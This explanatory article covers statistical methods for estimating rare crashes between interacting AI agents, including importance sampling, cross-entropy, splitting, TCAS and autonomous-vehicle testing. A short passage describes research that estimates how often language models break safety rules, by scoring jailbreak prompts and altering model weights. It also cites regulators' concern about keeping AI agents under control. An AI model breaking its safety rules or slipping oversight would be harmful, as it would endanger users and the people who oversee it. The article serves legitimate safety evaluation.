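# Simulating rare crises between AI systems when deployment supplies no data

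## Why crises between AI systems leave too little data to learn from

Crisis simulation is the study of dangerous interactions through models and exercises instead of real events. Traffic engineers, central banks and military planners used it long before today's AI, and they now apply it to interactions between AI systems, such as driverless cars at a junction, trading programs in a market, or language models that advise opposing sides in a conflict. In this field, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, whether a person, a firm or a program. A crisis is an interaction between agents that ends in serious harm, such as a fatal collision, a market crash or a military escalation that neither side wanted.

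Developers correct most faults in AI systems by releasing the system, watching it, and repairing what goes wrong, without simulating any crisis. What they learn from ordinary use, near misses, and accidents is called deployment feedback. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research institute RAND, describes the routine for driverless cars. A trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when a failure seems imminent, and the developers then work out what the car would have done otherwise. They can change the software and see whether the fault returns. If a car brakes hard for drifting plastic bags, for example, this will happen many times a week across a fleet and rarely hurt anyone, and the engineers will know within a month or so whether their repair worked.

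Some people would release a system early to get this feedback. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) includes the argument that driverless cars released early might match the average human driver sooner, and so save more lives overall. It also includes the worry that public anger over an inevitable crash could stop the whole industry.

Learning from deployment depends on three conditions. The fault has to occur often enough for people to notice it, and later to notice that it has stopped. The harm from each occurrence has to be bearable. The system has to stay much the same while they collect evidence. Crises between agents tend to violate all three conditions.

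Take rarity first, where driving gives a sense of scale. Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel, without a single death, to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If R is the probability that a car completes one mile without a fatality, then the probability that it completes n miles without one is R multiplied by itself n times. Even a car that falls short of the human standard may get through a long test by luck, so the test has to be long enough to make such luck unlikely. For a confidence level C, the required distance is

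n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, then 55 vehicles, drove roughly 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

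The figure is a lower bound, since it assumes a test in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough for injuries and ordinary crashes, which are far more common. Deployment can therefore supply enough data on minor crashes, but not on deaths. Fleets have grown since 2016, so the miles now accumulate faster. But the calculation covers fatal accidents of every kind, and the distance required rises in inverse proportion to the rate. If one road death in a hundred came from an encounter between two automated vehicles, demonstrating that rate would take a hundred times as many miles.

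Encounters are common on roads but not in finance or war, where the harm from a single crisis matters more than the wait for one to occur. Britain has one financial system, and regulators cannot let it fail several times to compare the failures. In her 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave central banks the task of ensuring that "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". An escalation between nuclear powers is the extreme case, because it would yield only one data point and might leave nobody able to learn from it.

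The calculation for driving also assumes that R is the same for every mile. A new software release changes R, so strictly speaking the count starts again unless the developer can argue that the old miles are still evidence about the new car. The problem is worse for interacting agents, because a developer can freeze its own system but not anyone else's. Finance shows how little relevant experience there can be. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026, 80 per cent of the financial firms that answered in full used AI agents to support decisions that stayed under human control, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Some 46 per cent had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22 per cent had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2 per cent had agents with broad autonomy. What these firms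 learn from closely controlled agents may not hold for the agents they deploy next.

### One junction

A road junction can illustrate the terms engineers use for these simulations. A driverless car approaches a crossing without traffic lights. A van comes from the left, and a cyclist waits on the far side. The car's developer wants to know whether the car will handle the situation safely, so the car is the *system under test*, the agent whose behaviour the simulation is meant to assess. The van's driver and the cyclist are *background agents*, the simulated parties the system under test meets. The episode, from approach to departure, is one *encounter*.

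The developer also has to decide how often each version of the episode should occur. For example, the developer might assume that a van arrives within two seconds of the car in one approach out of fifty, and that one van driver in a thousand fails to give way. Together, such assumptions make up the *nominal distribution*, the simulator's estimate of how often each situation and behaviour occurs in reality. Developers can base some of these assumptions on traffic records, but the records contain the least data on the rarest behaviours, which matter most for a crisis.

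Finally, the developer has to decide how the van moves. One option is to play back a recording of a real van. This works as long as the simulated car does what the car in the recording did. If the simulated car brakes half a second earlier, the van carries on regardless and may drive straight through a car that any real driver would have avoided. In a *closed-loop simulation*, the background agents react. The van slows when the car edges forward, the car responds to the slowing van, and so on until the encounter ends. Most questions about crises between agents need a closed loop, because the crisis consists of the agents' reactions to each other. The developer then has to build a simulated van driver who reacts as real van drivers do.

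### Why testing each agent is not enough

A second automated system, from another firm, could drive the van instead. If both firms have tuned their vehicles against human drivers, who nearly always hold back once another vehicle has clearly started to move, each vehicle creeps forward to go first and predicts that the other driver will stop. This works well with people, and each vehicle passes its tests. When the two vehicles meet, both make the same wrong prediction and brake too late. An inspection of either vehicle would find no broken part. Two very cautious vehicles would instead wait for each other indefinitely. Caution across a whole fleet can block streets, as it did in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when driverless taxis stalled at junctions with dead traffic lights.

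Testing every pair of driving systems would be tedious but manageable for the firms. With n different systems on the road, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Each system also meets copies of itself. When one firm out of twenty updates its software, the test results for twenty pairings go out of date, 19 with the other systems and one with its own copies.

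The main obstacle is the number of joint states. A joint state is the combined condition of every agent in an encounter, including where each one is, how fast it is moving, and what it is about to do. If we crudely allow each agent ten possible conditions, two agents have a hundred joint states and six have a million. The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents, much faster than the number of pairs, which grows roughly with the square. Not all joint states need testing, because most are harmless, many never arise, and neighbouring ones usually turn out alike. But nobody has a list of the few that matter, and testing one agent at a time will not produce it.

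*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles, computing centres and communication networks, distinguishes the reliability of each agent's own decisions from inter-agent trust. It defines inter-agent trust as the integrity of communication, coordination and delegated authority between agents. The survey recommends that developers evaluate both, because one agent's output becomes another's input and a small error can spread through the network. A crisis may also arise without such an error, as at the junction, where neither vehicle has made an error by the standard its developer set.

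The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the stability of the British financial system, also judged in November 2026 that agents could together destabilise the system even when each acts as intended, including through interactions between agents at different firms. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that manage money for consumers. Even if each agent does exactly what its owner wants, many may respond alike to the same news or incentive. Deposits and investments then move faster than before, markets become more volatile, and firms and authorities have less time to act. If a million agents moved savings to a safer bank in the same minute, the result would be a bank run, even though each agent was serving its customer well.

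In the same document, the committee wrote that recent incidents had given fresh evidence of how hard it is to keep AI agents under control and true to their intended aims, whether one at a time or in what it called "multi-agent dynamics". The sentence also appears in the summary of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). An engineer can learn very little from it, because the committee's record doesn't identify any of the incidents. The committee did name outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft, but it was making a separate point about the many firms that depend on one supplier. It also judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, which means there is hardly any experience of the interactions that worry the committee.

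### Four jobs for a simulation

The Bank was already testing the risks with scenario analysis and simulations rather than waiting for that experience, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Reuters was reporting on Breeden's letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), in which she disputed that the Bank's approach to AI was "wait and see", as Parliament's Treasury Committee had called it.

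People simulate crises for several purposes, though, and each requires different parts of the simulation to be realistic. They may want to find ways a crisis could happen, rehearse a response, supply training data, or estimate how often a crisis will occur. A simulator can be excellent for one of these purposes and useless for another. If half the simulated van drivers at the junction are reckless, the car's weaknesses will show up within an afternoon, but the collision rate can't be used to estimate how often the car would crash in real traffic.

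Finding ways a crisis could happen is the task that depends least on an accurate nominal distribution, because engineers need to know only that a situation could arise, not how common it is. The simulator still needs correct physics, background agents that do things real ones might do, and a system under test that behaves as it would in use. A failure caused by a simulated van jumping three metres sideways exposes nothing worth repairing. Such mistakes do fairly little harm, since engineers can examine each reported failure and discard the absurd ones. But they cannot examine failures that the simulator is unable to produce, so a search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety.

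In a rehearsal, the officials' situation needs to be realistic more than the behaviour of the AI systems does. Officials practising for a run on deposits need the information they would really have, with its gaps and delays, and the legal powers and telephone numbers they would really use. The exercise also needs to move as fast as a real crisis. If AI agents can empty a bank in twenty minutes, an exercise that gives officials an afternoon will teach them habits that fail in a real run. The cause of the crisis can be schematic. It may hardly matter which trading program sold first, provided that the participants face the decisions they would face in a real crisis. The Bank's committee does not expect to prevent every disruption, but it wants the system to contain disruption, keep critical services going and recover. Practice can improve all of these even if the scenario never happens.

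Simulated crises can also serve as training data, the examples from which an AI system learns its behaviour. A car may meet a van that ignores the right of way once in several years of real driving, but ten thousand times in a night of simulation. The simulator has to get right what the car perceives and what follows from each action it might take. This requires a closed loop, because the car will try things that no recording contains. Errors are more dangerous here than in a search, since the learning process can exploit them without anyone noticing. If simulated van drivers always stop in time, the car learns that pushing in is safe and does the same on real roads. The mix of crises and ordinary driving also matters, though it doesn't have to be as precise as for an estimate. A car trained mostly on disasters may become so timid that it causes trouble itself.

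Estimating how often a crisis will occur is the most demanding of the four jobs. The background agents must behave realistically, the consequences must be right, and the nominal distribution must be accurate where data are scarcest. Engineers can simulate dangerous cases more often than they occur and then weight the results to correct for this, a technique called importance sampling. But this recovers the true rate only if the nominal distribution is correct. If one van driver in a hundred fails to give way, and the simulator assumes one in a thousand, the estimated rate of the resulting collisions will be about ten times too low, however many encounters the engineers simulate.

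## Estimating a rare probability from simulated encounters

The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to draw encounters at random from the nominal distribution, run each one and calculate the fraction that end in a crash. Statisticians call this plain, or crude, Monte Carlo simulation. With enough runs, the estimate converges to the simulator's own crash rate, but rare crashes require a very large number of runs.

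### What plain simulation costs

Let p be the probability that an encounter ends in a crash, and N the number of encounters the engineers simulate. They score each run 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and their estimate of p is the average score. A single score has variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and p. For rare events the error matters only in relation to p, since an error of one in 100,000 is trivial for a coin toss and ruinous for a crash rate of one in a million. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error,

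e = √((1 − p) / (N p)) ≈ 1 / √(N p),

and solving for N gives

N ≈ 1 / (p e²).

The engineers can expect to see N p crashes, and the formula's error depends only on that number. An error of 10 per cent requires about 100 crashes, and an error of 1 per cent requires 10,000, however rare crashes are. If one encounter in a million ends in a crash, 100 crashes require 100 million runs. For a 1 per cent error at the same rarity, Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013) give a figure of ten billion runs in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*. At one second per run, 100 million runs would occupy a single computer for more than three years, though many computers can share the work.

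### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

In importance sampling, the engineers draw encounters from a *sampling distribution* that makes crashes common. Write f(x) for the probability of encounter x under the nominal distribution and g(x) for its probability under the sampling distribution. The weight that corrects the result is the *likelihood ratio*,

W(x) = f(x) / g(x).

If an encounter x comes up a thousand times more often in the simulation than it should, each occurrence gets a weight W(x) of 1/1000. Let I(x) be 1 if encounter x ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate of p is then the average of I(x) W(x) over all N runs.

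This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions of the whole exercise would equal p. To see why, take the expected contribution of one run, which is the probability of drawing each encounter times what that encounter adds:

Σ g(x) · I(x) · f(x)/g(x) = Σ f(x) · I(x) = p.

The g cancels. Any sampling distribution therefore has the right average, as long as it gives some chance to every encounter that can crash under the nominal distribution. The variance of the estimate is another matter:

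(1/N) · (Σ g(x) · I(x) · W(x)² − p²).

The variance depends on the squared weights, so a crash with a very large weight increases it greatly. The ideal sampling distribution would draw only crashes, in proportion to their nominal probabilities. Every run would then have a weight of exactly p, the variance would be zero, and one run would be enough. De Boer, Kroese and colleagues (2005) point out in *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* that this distribution cannot be written down directly, because its formula contains p, the probability being estimated.

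Suppose that two agents each behave abnormally in one encounter in 1,000, independently of each other, and that they crash if and only if both do. Then p is one in a million, and plain simulation needs about 100 million runs for 10 per cent error. Suppose instead that the simulator makes each agent abnormal with probability 0.3. Both are then abnormal in 9 per cent of runs, and every crash has the weight (0.001/0.3)², or about 0.0000111. Because the weights are equal, the estimate varies only with the number of crashes. The variance of a single run, relative to p², is (1 − 0.09)/0.09, or about 10.1, and dividing by e² = 0.01 gives about 1,010 runs. About 91 of these runs end in a crash, which gives an estimate of 91 × 0.0000111 / 1,010, or about one in a million.

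| Probability of abnormal behaviour in the simulator | Runs that crash | Weight of each crash | Runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for both agents (plain simulation) | 0.0001% | 1 | 100 million |
| 0.3 for one agent, 0.001 for the other | 0.03% | 0.0033 | 333,000 |
| 0.3 for both | 9% | 0.0000111 | 1,010 |
| 0.9 for both | 81% | 0.00000123 | 23 |
| 1 for both | 100% | 0.000001 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the ideal distribution. Its weight is p, the probability being estimated, so an engineer would already need to know the answer to use it.

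### A cause missing from the simulator

The example depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose that in one encounter in 100,000 something disturbs both agents at once, such as low sun in both sets of cameras, an error in a map that both firms bought, or a power cut like the one that stalled driverless taxis in San Francisco. Suppose also that whenever this happens, both agents behave abnormally and crash. The true rate is then about 11 in a million, with ten from the shared cause and one from coincidence.

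If the simulator leaves out the shared cause, it will still give an estimate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10 per cent. Running it a hundred times longer cuts the standard error to 1 per cent but doesn't correct the estimate. The engineers calculate the standard error from the differences between simulated runs, so it only measures how far the estimate may be from the simulator's own rate.

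An "unbiased" estimate is also unbiased only relative to the nominal distribution. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues train simulated traffic to provoke crashes. They define an unbiased estimate as one with the same mathematical expectation as testing in their simulated naturalistic environment. Whether cars crash as often in that environment as on real roads depends on the data used to build it.

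Testing each agent by itself would hardly reveal the shared cause, which raises each agent's rate of abnormal behaviour from 1,000 to about 1,010 per million encounters. By the formula for plain simulation, measuring such a rate to within 1 per cent takes ten million encounters, and even then the increase would be no larger than the standard error. Joint misbehaviour would reveal the cause much sooner, but in this example a crash consists of the agents misbehaving together.

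An engineer who suspects a shared cause can add it to the simulator and oversample it, but its rate has to come from evidence outside the simulator, such as outage logs or a study of which components the two agents share.

### Learning where the crashes are

With two agents and one known way to crash, choosing the sampling distribution was easy. Usually the system under test is a black box, and the engineers don't know which combinations of speed, timing and visibility will make it fail. With the *cross-entropy method*, they can use the simulation to find these combinations. The method requires a score for how close each run came to disaster, such as the smallest gap between two vehicles, and a family of sampling distributions with adjustable parameters, such as the average speed of the van. In Kroese and colleagues' version for rare events, the engineers proceed as follows.

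1. They draw a modest number of encounters, say 1,000, from the nominal distribution. Probably none will crash.
2. They rank the runs by score, keep the most dangerous tenth, and use the mildest of these as a provisional threshold for "failure".
3. They adjust the parameters until the sampling distribution resembles the dangerous runs, counting each one by its likelihood ratio. For many common distributions this is just a weighted average. The new average speed of the van is its weighted average speed in the dangerous runs.
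4. They draw new encounters from the adjusted distribution and repeat steps 2 and 3. The threshold moves outward each time, until it reaches an actual crash.
5. They freeze the distribution, draw a large new sample from it, and compute the importance sampling estimate.

The name comes from step 3, where the weighted average gives the parameters that minimize the cross-entropy between the ideal distribution g* and a candidate g for the current threshold. In this literature, cross-entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ g*(x) ln(g*(x)/g(x)), which measures the mismatch between the two distributions.

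de Boer and colleagues tried the method on a small network with five links of random length, where the rare event is that the shortest route across exceeds a set limit. Plain simulation with 100 million runs gave 13.0 in a million, with 3 per cent error. With the cross-entropy method, five rounds of 1,000 runs and a final sample of 100,000 gave 13.4 in a million with the same error, in about a two-thousandth of the computing time. The adjustments raised the average length of the first link from 0.25 to 1.69 but left the third almost where it was, at 0.13 instead of 0.10. Nobody had told the program that the third link hardly mattered.

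The method becomes less reliable as the number of variables grows. Kroese and colleagues used it to estimate the chance of at least 48 heads in 80 tosses of a coin that lands heads one time in ten. The true value is about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸, but a typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸ with a reported standard error of 30 per cent, so the true value was more than five reported standard errors away. They note that a larger sample in the fitting rounds improves the estimate considerably. However, they could see that the estimate was wrong because they knew the true value, which an engineer testing a car does not.

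### Reaching a crash in stages

*Multilevel splitting* does without a sampling distribution. It also starts from a score, but the engineers divide the path to disaster into levels, for example a gap below five metres, then below three, then below one, then contact. The probability of a crash is the product of the steps:

p = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(crash | last level).

A probability of one in a million can be split into six steps of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The engineers run a batch of encounters and record the fraction that reaches the first level. They replace the rest with copies of those that reached it. Then they change each copy slightly at random, making the van a little faster or the cyclist a little later, and accept only changes that keep the run beyond the level and preserve the nominal proportions among such runs. They measure the fraction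 of this new batch that reaches the second level, and repeat the process for the remaining levels. They need no likelihood ratio, because at every stage the batch follows the nominal distribution, restricted to encounters that have already reached the current level.

The engineers can set the levels during the simulation instead of guessing them in advance. In the adaptive version that *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) describes, they discard a fixed fraction of the runs at each stage and use the worst score among the survivors as the next level. Steps of equal probability are also the most efficient, according to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015). With six steps of one in ten and n independent runs at each, the relative variances add up to about 54/n. An error of 10 per cent then requires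 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain simulation.

Real batches take more computation than that, since a slightly altered copy resembles its parent and adds less information than a new run. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proved that the estimate is unbiased, but only where engineers can draw fully independent runs beyond each level. In practice, splitting seems to handle large numbers of variables better than cross-entropy does. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) applied splitting to a simulated motorway lane change, using the distance to breaking a formalised traffic rule as the score. Splitting gave better estimates than plain simulation or importance sampling, from fewer runs.

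Cross-entropy and splitting both use near misses to guide simulations toward crashes. This works well for vehicles, because a gap of half a metre is plainly worse than a gap of five, but less well for language-model agents, because a failure such as deleting a customer database either happens or doesn't. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses this problem by learning a score from data. To study prompts that break a model's safety rules, it uses the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content.

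Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead build the sampling distribution from the language model itself. They alter a copy of its weights until the copy produces the unwanted output far more often, then correct for the change with likelihood ratios. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in two small models whose true rates they could check. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain simulation, even counting the training. The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, the error at the 95th percentile averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

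Language models have one advantage over vans, which is that the nominal distribution of a model's own choices is known exactly, because the model assigns a probability to every word it might produce. But Yang and colleagues hold the prompt fixed. In an encounter between agents, much of the prompt is what the other agent has just written, and engineers must again assume how often it writes such things unless they can run that agent too.

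### When a few runs decide the estimate

A sampling distribution that works for two agents can produce a very unreliable estimate for forty. Suppose the pair from the worked example, without the shared cause, is on a street with 38 bystanders. Each bystander also behaves abnormally once in 1,000 encounters, but none of them affects the crash. An engineer who doesn't know which agents matter samples abnormal behavior with probability 0.3 for each of the forty.

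The pair still crashes in 9 per cent of runs, but the likelihood ratio is now a product of forty factors, 1/300 for each abnormal agent and about 1.43 for each normal one. In a typical crash, about eleven bystanders also behave abnormally, so the run's weight is around 10⁻²⁸, which is effectively zero. Only crashes in which nearly all the bystanders behave normally contribute meaningfully to the estimate. When all 38 do, the weight is about 8, but this happens in only one crash out of 770,000.

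By the variance formula, 10 per cent error now requires about 790 million runs, eight times as many as plain simulation. An engineer who stops after 1,010 runs will have recorded about 90 crashes, but about 98 times in 100 the estimate will be thousands of times too low. The estimate is still unbiased because, on very rare occasions, it is enormously too high, which balances the average. The engineer can fix this by oversampling only the pair and leaving the bystanders at their nominal rates, where their factors equal 1, but this requires knowing which systems matter to the crash.

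Yang and colleagues explain that long texts cause the same problem because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for each word or word fragment. If the altered model differs from the original by 5 per cent at each of 200 steps, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 17,000.

Engineers can often detect this failure by looking at the weights. A common check is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a hundred crashes, it is 100 if the weights are equal and close to 1 if one crash holds nearly all the weight. This check would usually detect the failure on the street with forty agents.

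### Failures that nobody samples

Checking the weights won't help if a whole class of failures never appears in the simulations. In the junction example, suppose that the van's speed follows a bell curve. The car's engineers know that it crashes if the van is at least four standard deviations faster than usual, so they centre their sampling distribution on very fast vans. Unknown to them, the car also crashes if the van is at least three standard deviations slower than usual, because it interprets the low speed as giving way.

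Ten thousand runs will give a crash rate of about 32 in a million, with a reported error of about 2 per cent. The true rate in the same simulator is about 1,380 in a million, more than forty times that. The estimate is formally unbiased because the sampling distribution includes slow vans, but a van that slow comes up only once in 780 billion runs, and its weight would be almost 500 million or more. Until one is sampled, the weights look normal and the estimate is stable, even though it is far too low.

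Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that, in this arrangement, the estimate approaches the probability of the region the engineers know about as failures become rarer, while the measured error stays small enough to look acceptable. They also showed this in an experiment with two failure regions and 30,000 runs. The cross-entropy method, restricted to a single bell curve, found one region and gave an estimate about 50 per cent too low. Its measured relative error, which they define as variance divided by the squared mean, was mostly under 5 per cent. Splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 per cent too low. A version of the cross-entropy method with two bell curves did well, but its users had to allow for two regions in advance.

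*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving simulation that used a stand-in for the car under test to decide which overtaking manoeuvres to oversample. When the stand-in drove more cautiously than the car, it stayed out of trouble in situations where the car crashed, so the simulation hardly ever sampled those situations and its estimate never converged to the true crash rate. Using three stand-ins with different driving styles fixed the problem for all three cars tested, but this works only if each of the car's weaknesses also appears in at least one stand-in.

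### Bounding what the samples missed

Engineers who can't be sure of finding every failure can try to prove that the failure rate is below some ceiling. Arief and colleagues start with a batch of encounters from any search method and train a neural network to separate the dangerous ones from the safe ones. They then enlarge the dangerous region until it contains every encounter they can't prove safe from the data. Importance sampling on the enlarged region gives an upper bound on the crash rate. To avoid missing part of the region, they compute the most likely encounter in each portion and sample around all of them. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

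A finite batch of simulated runs can prove an untested encounter safe only with an added assumption. Arief and colleagues assume orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if an encounter ends in a crash, every encounter at least as extreme in all respects does too. Any encounter milder in all respects than a safe run is therefore also safe. The assumption is plausible when one car follows another, since harder braking by the car in front is generally worse. They report that in such a test, about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, could establish whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. Plain simulation would have taken 3.7 months.

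Crossing traffic violates the monotonicity assumption. A van that arrives one second early may hit the car, while one that arrives four seconds early passes before the car gets there. Such cases are probably common in encounters between agents that react to each other, because a slightly odd move can be harder to interpret than a very odd one. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold without monotonicity, and suggest learning a transformed description of the encounter that is monotonic.

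They also assumed that the random inputs follow bell curves. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to other distributions without heavy tails. Both versions assume that the nominal distribution is known, so for the two agents with a hidden shared cause, the method could certify an upper bound just above one in a million when the true rate is eleven in a million.

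The more recent *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) describes a method that does not assume monotonicity. It adds a heavy-tailed component to the sampling distribution so that early rounds include some runs far from the failures already found, then phases that component out. On the paper's test problems, the method was faster and more accurate than an established form of the cross-entropy method, but it gives no upper bound on the probability of failures it may have missed.

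In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) draw a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the remaining 1 − α from the nominal distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If the engineers at the junction had drawn half of their 10,000 runs from each distribution, about seven of the 5,000 nominal runs would have contained a disastrously slow van, each with a weight of about 2, and the estimate would have been roughly right.

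Because the weights have a maximum, W_max, Dietrich and colleagues can derive a bound that holds for a finite number of runs. With probability at least 1 − β,

p ≤ Z + √(2 V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)),

where Z is the importance sampling estimate and V is the variance of the weighted scores. They tested it on a car with adaptive cruise control that had to brake behind another vehicle. Its supposedly safe starting conditions assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, and the simulated car managed only 3. The bound closed in on the true failure rate roughly in proportion to 1/N, where plain simulation improves with 1/√N.

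For very rare crashes, the last term of the formula greatly increases the number of runs needed. At 95 per cent confidence and α = 0.5, it is about 17/N, so a ceiling of one in a million takes at least 17 million runs, even if none of them crashes. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths, three million plain runs without a crash would establish the same ceiling. Even with perfectly aimed runs, the new bound is tighter than the plain one only when there are enough runs for plain simulation to produce about a hundred crashes.

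## Accelerated testing of autonomous vehicles

Aviation engineers estimated the risk of rare encounters from simulations decades before carmakers did. Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. If a collision threatens, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to climb, descend or level off. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that they don't send both pilots the same way.

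A test flight can try only a few situations, so engineers simulate millions, and they need a nominal distribution to draw them from. *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory built such a distribution from about a year of data from 130 American radars. The model covers roughly the last minute before two aircraft pass each other, and assumes that air traffic control has already failed to keep them apart.

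The engineers turned the radar returns into smooth tracks. For an aircraft descending at a given rate, in a given altitude layer and class of airspace, they counted how often each possible rate followed a moment later. By drawing from these counts step by step, a computer generates new flight paths that resemble the recorded ones. The hard part is deciding which variables depend on which. In the model for aircraft flying without air traffic control, linking every variable to every other would have required 7.65 million numbers, far more than the data could supply, while linking none would have required only 16 but lost relationships such as the one between turning and climbing. The engineers scored many ways of linking the variables by how well they explained the radar data, and the best one required 9,296 numbers.

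The engineers built a separate model for encounters in which a controller is talking to at least one of the aircraft. A controller who sees the conflict may already have told one pilot to turn, so the two flight paths are related, and the engineers had to sample them as a pair.

### The risk ratio

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used the controlled-airspace model to decide whether airlines should replace version 7.0 of the software. They drew 500,000 encounters by importance sampling and ran each one with different equipment and different pilot behaviour. In place of collisions they counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their main result was the risk ratio,

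RR = P(near collision | encounter, with TCAS) / P(near collision | encounter, without TCAS).

Without TCAS, about one encounter in 320 ended in a near collision. With version 7.1 in both aircraft and both pilots following its instructions, the risk fell to 1.59 per cent of that, or about one near collision in 20,000 encounters.

| Encounter | Version 7.0, US model | Version 7.1, US model | Version 7.0, European model |
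|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots obey | 1.61% | 1.59% | 2.0% |
| One pilot ignores the advisory | 9.85% | 9.61% | 23.1% |
| Other aircraft has no TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 23.1% |

The last column comes from an earlier study that used a European encounter model. The software is the same as in the first column, but the ratio with one disobedient pilot is more than twice as high. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how many aircraft were flying level: 60 to 75 per cent in the American model, against 35 to 55 per cent in the European one. TCAS is worse at predicting the altitude of an aircraft that is climbing or descending.

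They also separated near collisions that TCAS failed to prevent from those it caused. With version 7.0 and two pilots who followed the advisories, the near collisions TCAS caused made up 0.31 of the 1.61 percentage points of remaining risk. When one pilot ignored the advisory, they made up 4.49 of 9.85. Nearly half of the remaining risk in that case therefore came from one aircraft making a manoeuvre that relied on the other aircraft also following its advisory.

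### What the flight records showed

Modellers in Europe had used simulation to find a related flaw in early 2000. If the other aircraft did something unexpected, TCAS could fail to reverse its advice in time. Monitoring of real flights from 2001 to 2005 later found such cases. According to Espindle and colleagues, the flaw is believed to have contributed to a near collision over Japan in January 2001 and the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. Engineers were still assessing the repair in 2009.

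Monitoring also showed that one TCAS instruction was badly worded. "Adjust vertical speed" always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but a surprising number of pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 uses the plainer instruction "level off" instead.

The simulated pilots were simpler than real ones, because they either responded correctly after five seconds or did nothing. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later checked real responses against radar recordings, and *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022) reports that pilots often did not fly the advisories correctly. The study covered nine million flight hours, according to Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* Pilots followed 38 per cent of advisories and ignored or flew opposite to 58 per cent. The opposite manoeuvres alone came to 34 per cent, according to *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, by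 the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA. Twelve seconds after the advisory, compliance was much better, but pilots were still not flying almost a third of advisories correctly.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each pilot obeys with probability r, independently of the other, and that TCAS achieves nothing if neither does. The overall risk ratio for version 7.1 is then

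r² × 1.59% + 2r(1 − r) × 9.61% + (1 − r)² × 100%.

If every pilot obeys, this is 1.59 per cent. If two thirds obey, it is about 16 per cent, and if 38 per cent obey, about 43 per cent. The true figure could be lower, because nearly all encounters would end safely without TCAS and pilots may obey more readily when they are in real danger. It could also be higher, since a wrong manoeuvre can be worse than none. Simulating more encounters would not have resolved this uncertainty, because the share of pilots who obey was an input to the simulation.

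### Leaving most of the traffic alone

Simulating driving is a larger problem than simulating the last minute of an encounter between two aircraft, because a car may drive for half an hour among dozens of vehicles, each of which can brake or change lanes at any moment. If engineers make all of these vehicles reckless, the weights become useless, as they did for the street with forty agents. *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles with Naturalistic and Adversarial Environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this with a naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, in which the background vehicles behave like human drivers almost all the time. Only the vehicle best placed to cause a crash behaves differently, and only at moments when it could cause one.

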